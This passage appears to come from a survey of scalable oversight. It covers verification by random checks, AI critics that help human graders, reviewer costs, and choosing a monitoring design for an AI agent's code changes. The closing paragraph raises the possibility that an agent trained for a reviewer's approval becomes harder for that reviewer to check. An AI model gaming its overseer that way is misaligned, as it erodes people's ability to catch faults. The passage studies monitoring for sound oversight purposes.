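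If the person can make mistakes, a false claim passes one check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The person can accept the claim once the product of these bounds over all passed checks is at most δ.

Random questions are a poor way to find a single fault in a long list, as in the example of the misread receipt. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, which means it meets 100 requirements. If the schedule violates exactly one, a randomly chosen check finds the violation with probability 1/100, so q is 0.99. If the organiser checks correctly 90% of the time, the probability that one check misses the violation is 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991. It takes 332 passed checks to bring the product of these probabilities down to 5%. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks, and would find any given conflict 99% of the time if the organiser's mistakes were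 independent.

Random checks work much better when each one is likely to reveal any error. To test whether a table of numbers C is the product of two others, A and B, a person can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, so a wrong C has at most about a 3% chance of passing five such checks. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this method could meet a 5% error limit that multiplying the tables directly would exceed, because a person is more likely to make a mistake in one long calculation. But they assumed the human error rates, and direct multiplication would also meet the limit if the long calculation were half as difficult as they assumed.

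Nobody has yet tested whether people can carry out such checks reliably enough. Still, the account identifies what ordinary conversations with an AI system lack, which is a way to know how likely the questions are to expose a false claim. People ask whatever occurs to them and stop when they feel satisfied, so they can't tell how strong the evidence for a claim is when it holds up to their questions.

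### Critics that help human graders

People can also remain the judges and use a critic as an assistant. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to point out problems in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew where a bug was, they could tell which critiques had found it. A reward model learned to predict their rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model would rank highly.

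For programs with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. Critics that listed more problems found more real bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second contractors gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. This comparison overstates how much reading a critique helps, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

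The information an assistant shows people can matter as much as how good the assistant is. In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check 1,918 factual statements. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when a majority vote of people decided the 280 statements on which the AI was least confident. People did better on those statements when they also saw the evidence the AI had found, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

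Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict as well did not help, because they followed the AI when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments, as in a one-round debate, prevented this, but people were no more accurate than without assistance. It is also uncertain how much the evidence helped, because the people shown it had often had more practice than the unassisted people they were compared with. In a later round, practised people without assistance brought the overall figure to 90.3%. By then, evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

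OpenAI later put a successor to CriticGPT into everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that can read a whole code repository and run programs, whereas CriticGPT saw only a short piece of code. It reviews every proposed change at OpenAI, and when it leaves a comment, authors change their code 52.7% of the time. That figure shows that people find many of the comments worth acting on, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses.

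Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, since developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. They want to show a comment only if

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is positive. Suppose it takes ten minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm wastes another five. A comment about a bug that would cost an hour is worth showing if it has more than a 23% chance of being right. If the bug would cost only 12 minutes, the chance must exceed 88%.

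AI-written reviews of scientific papers raise the same problem. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that participants at the AAAI-26 conference valued the thoroughness of these reviews but complained that they were too long, nitpicked, and made factual errors that could mislead the human reviewers.

### What each design costs

The simplest measure of cost is the number of model calls needed to judge an answer that already exists:

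| Design | Calls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, or the verifier from a prover-verifier game | 1 | 1 |
| Critique, then judgment | 2 | 2 |
| Critique, rebuttal, then judgment | 3 | 3 |
| Questioning that ends on the verifier's turn t | 2t − 1 | 5 for three turns |
| n agents discussing for r rounds | n(r + 1) | 9 for three agents and two rounds |

Shu's seven evaluators each gave a first verdict and then went through three rounds of discussion, which took 28 calls per program. Repeated votes also add calls. Kenton and colleagues' judge voted eight times, so one critique and its judgment took nine calls.

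Calls also differ in price. A judge costs more to run if it reads a long critique as well as the answer, and a small verifier costs less than a large one. During use, one critique was enough, so a rebuttal is rarely worth the extra call, though it did help a weakened judge in training. Developers can also use the expensive design only for doubtful cases. If every answer gets one evaluator call and the least certain fifth also get a critique and a second judgment, the average is 1.4 calls per answer.

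### Choosing a design for code changes

Suppose an AI agent writes 1,000 code changes a month that pass a company's tests, and 100 of them still contain a fault. People can't read all 1,000, so they read only the ones a model flags.

The company first needs labelled changes from this agent. Finding 100 faulty ones by reading at random would mean reading about 1,000. It can get examples sooner by collecting changes that later needed repair and by inserting bugs, as McAleese and colleagues did. Inserted bugs differ from natural ones, so it should also label a random sample of ordinary changes. It then tries each design on the same set. The results, scaled to a month's work, might be:

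| Design | Calls per change | Faulty changes passed | Sound changes flagged | Changes people read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 1 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| Critic's own verdict | 1 | 27 | 90 | 163 |
| Critic and judge | 2 | 25 | 72 | 147 |

The critic and judge catch 15 more faults than the evaluator and give people 42 more changes to read. At 20 minutes per change, the extra reading takes 14 hours, or 56 minutes per extra fault caught. The critic is worth having if keeping a fault from reaching users is worth more than 56 minutes of reading.

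The critic's own verdicts catch nearly as many faults as the judge's, so the judge needs another justification. Adding it saves people from reading 16 changes, which takes over five hours. The company should therefore keep the judge if 1,000 extra calls cost less than those hours of work. However, with labels for only 100 faulty changes, a measured miss rate of 25% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 34%, so the company can't conclude anything from the two-fault difference between these designs. It should also measure how often readers recognise the fault in a flagged change, since the calculation assumes that they always do.

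For code, the company can improve the design further by asking the critic for an input on which the program fails and the output the program should give, then running the program. A person only has to confirm that the expected output is right. The judge is then needed only for faults that no short test can show, such as some security weaknesses.

The company would have to measure everything again if it started training the agent on the verdicts. Trębacz and colleagues advise against using the same reviewer for training and for everyday code. A checker used in training should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises more false alarms, and it can use information about the task that a reviewer of everyday code lacks. An agent trained to get the everyday reviewer's approval might also become harder for that reviewer to check.
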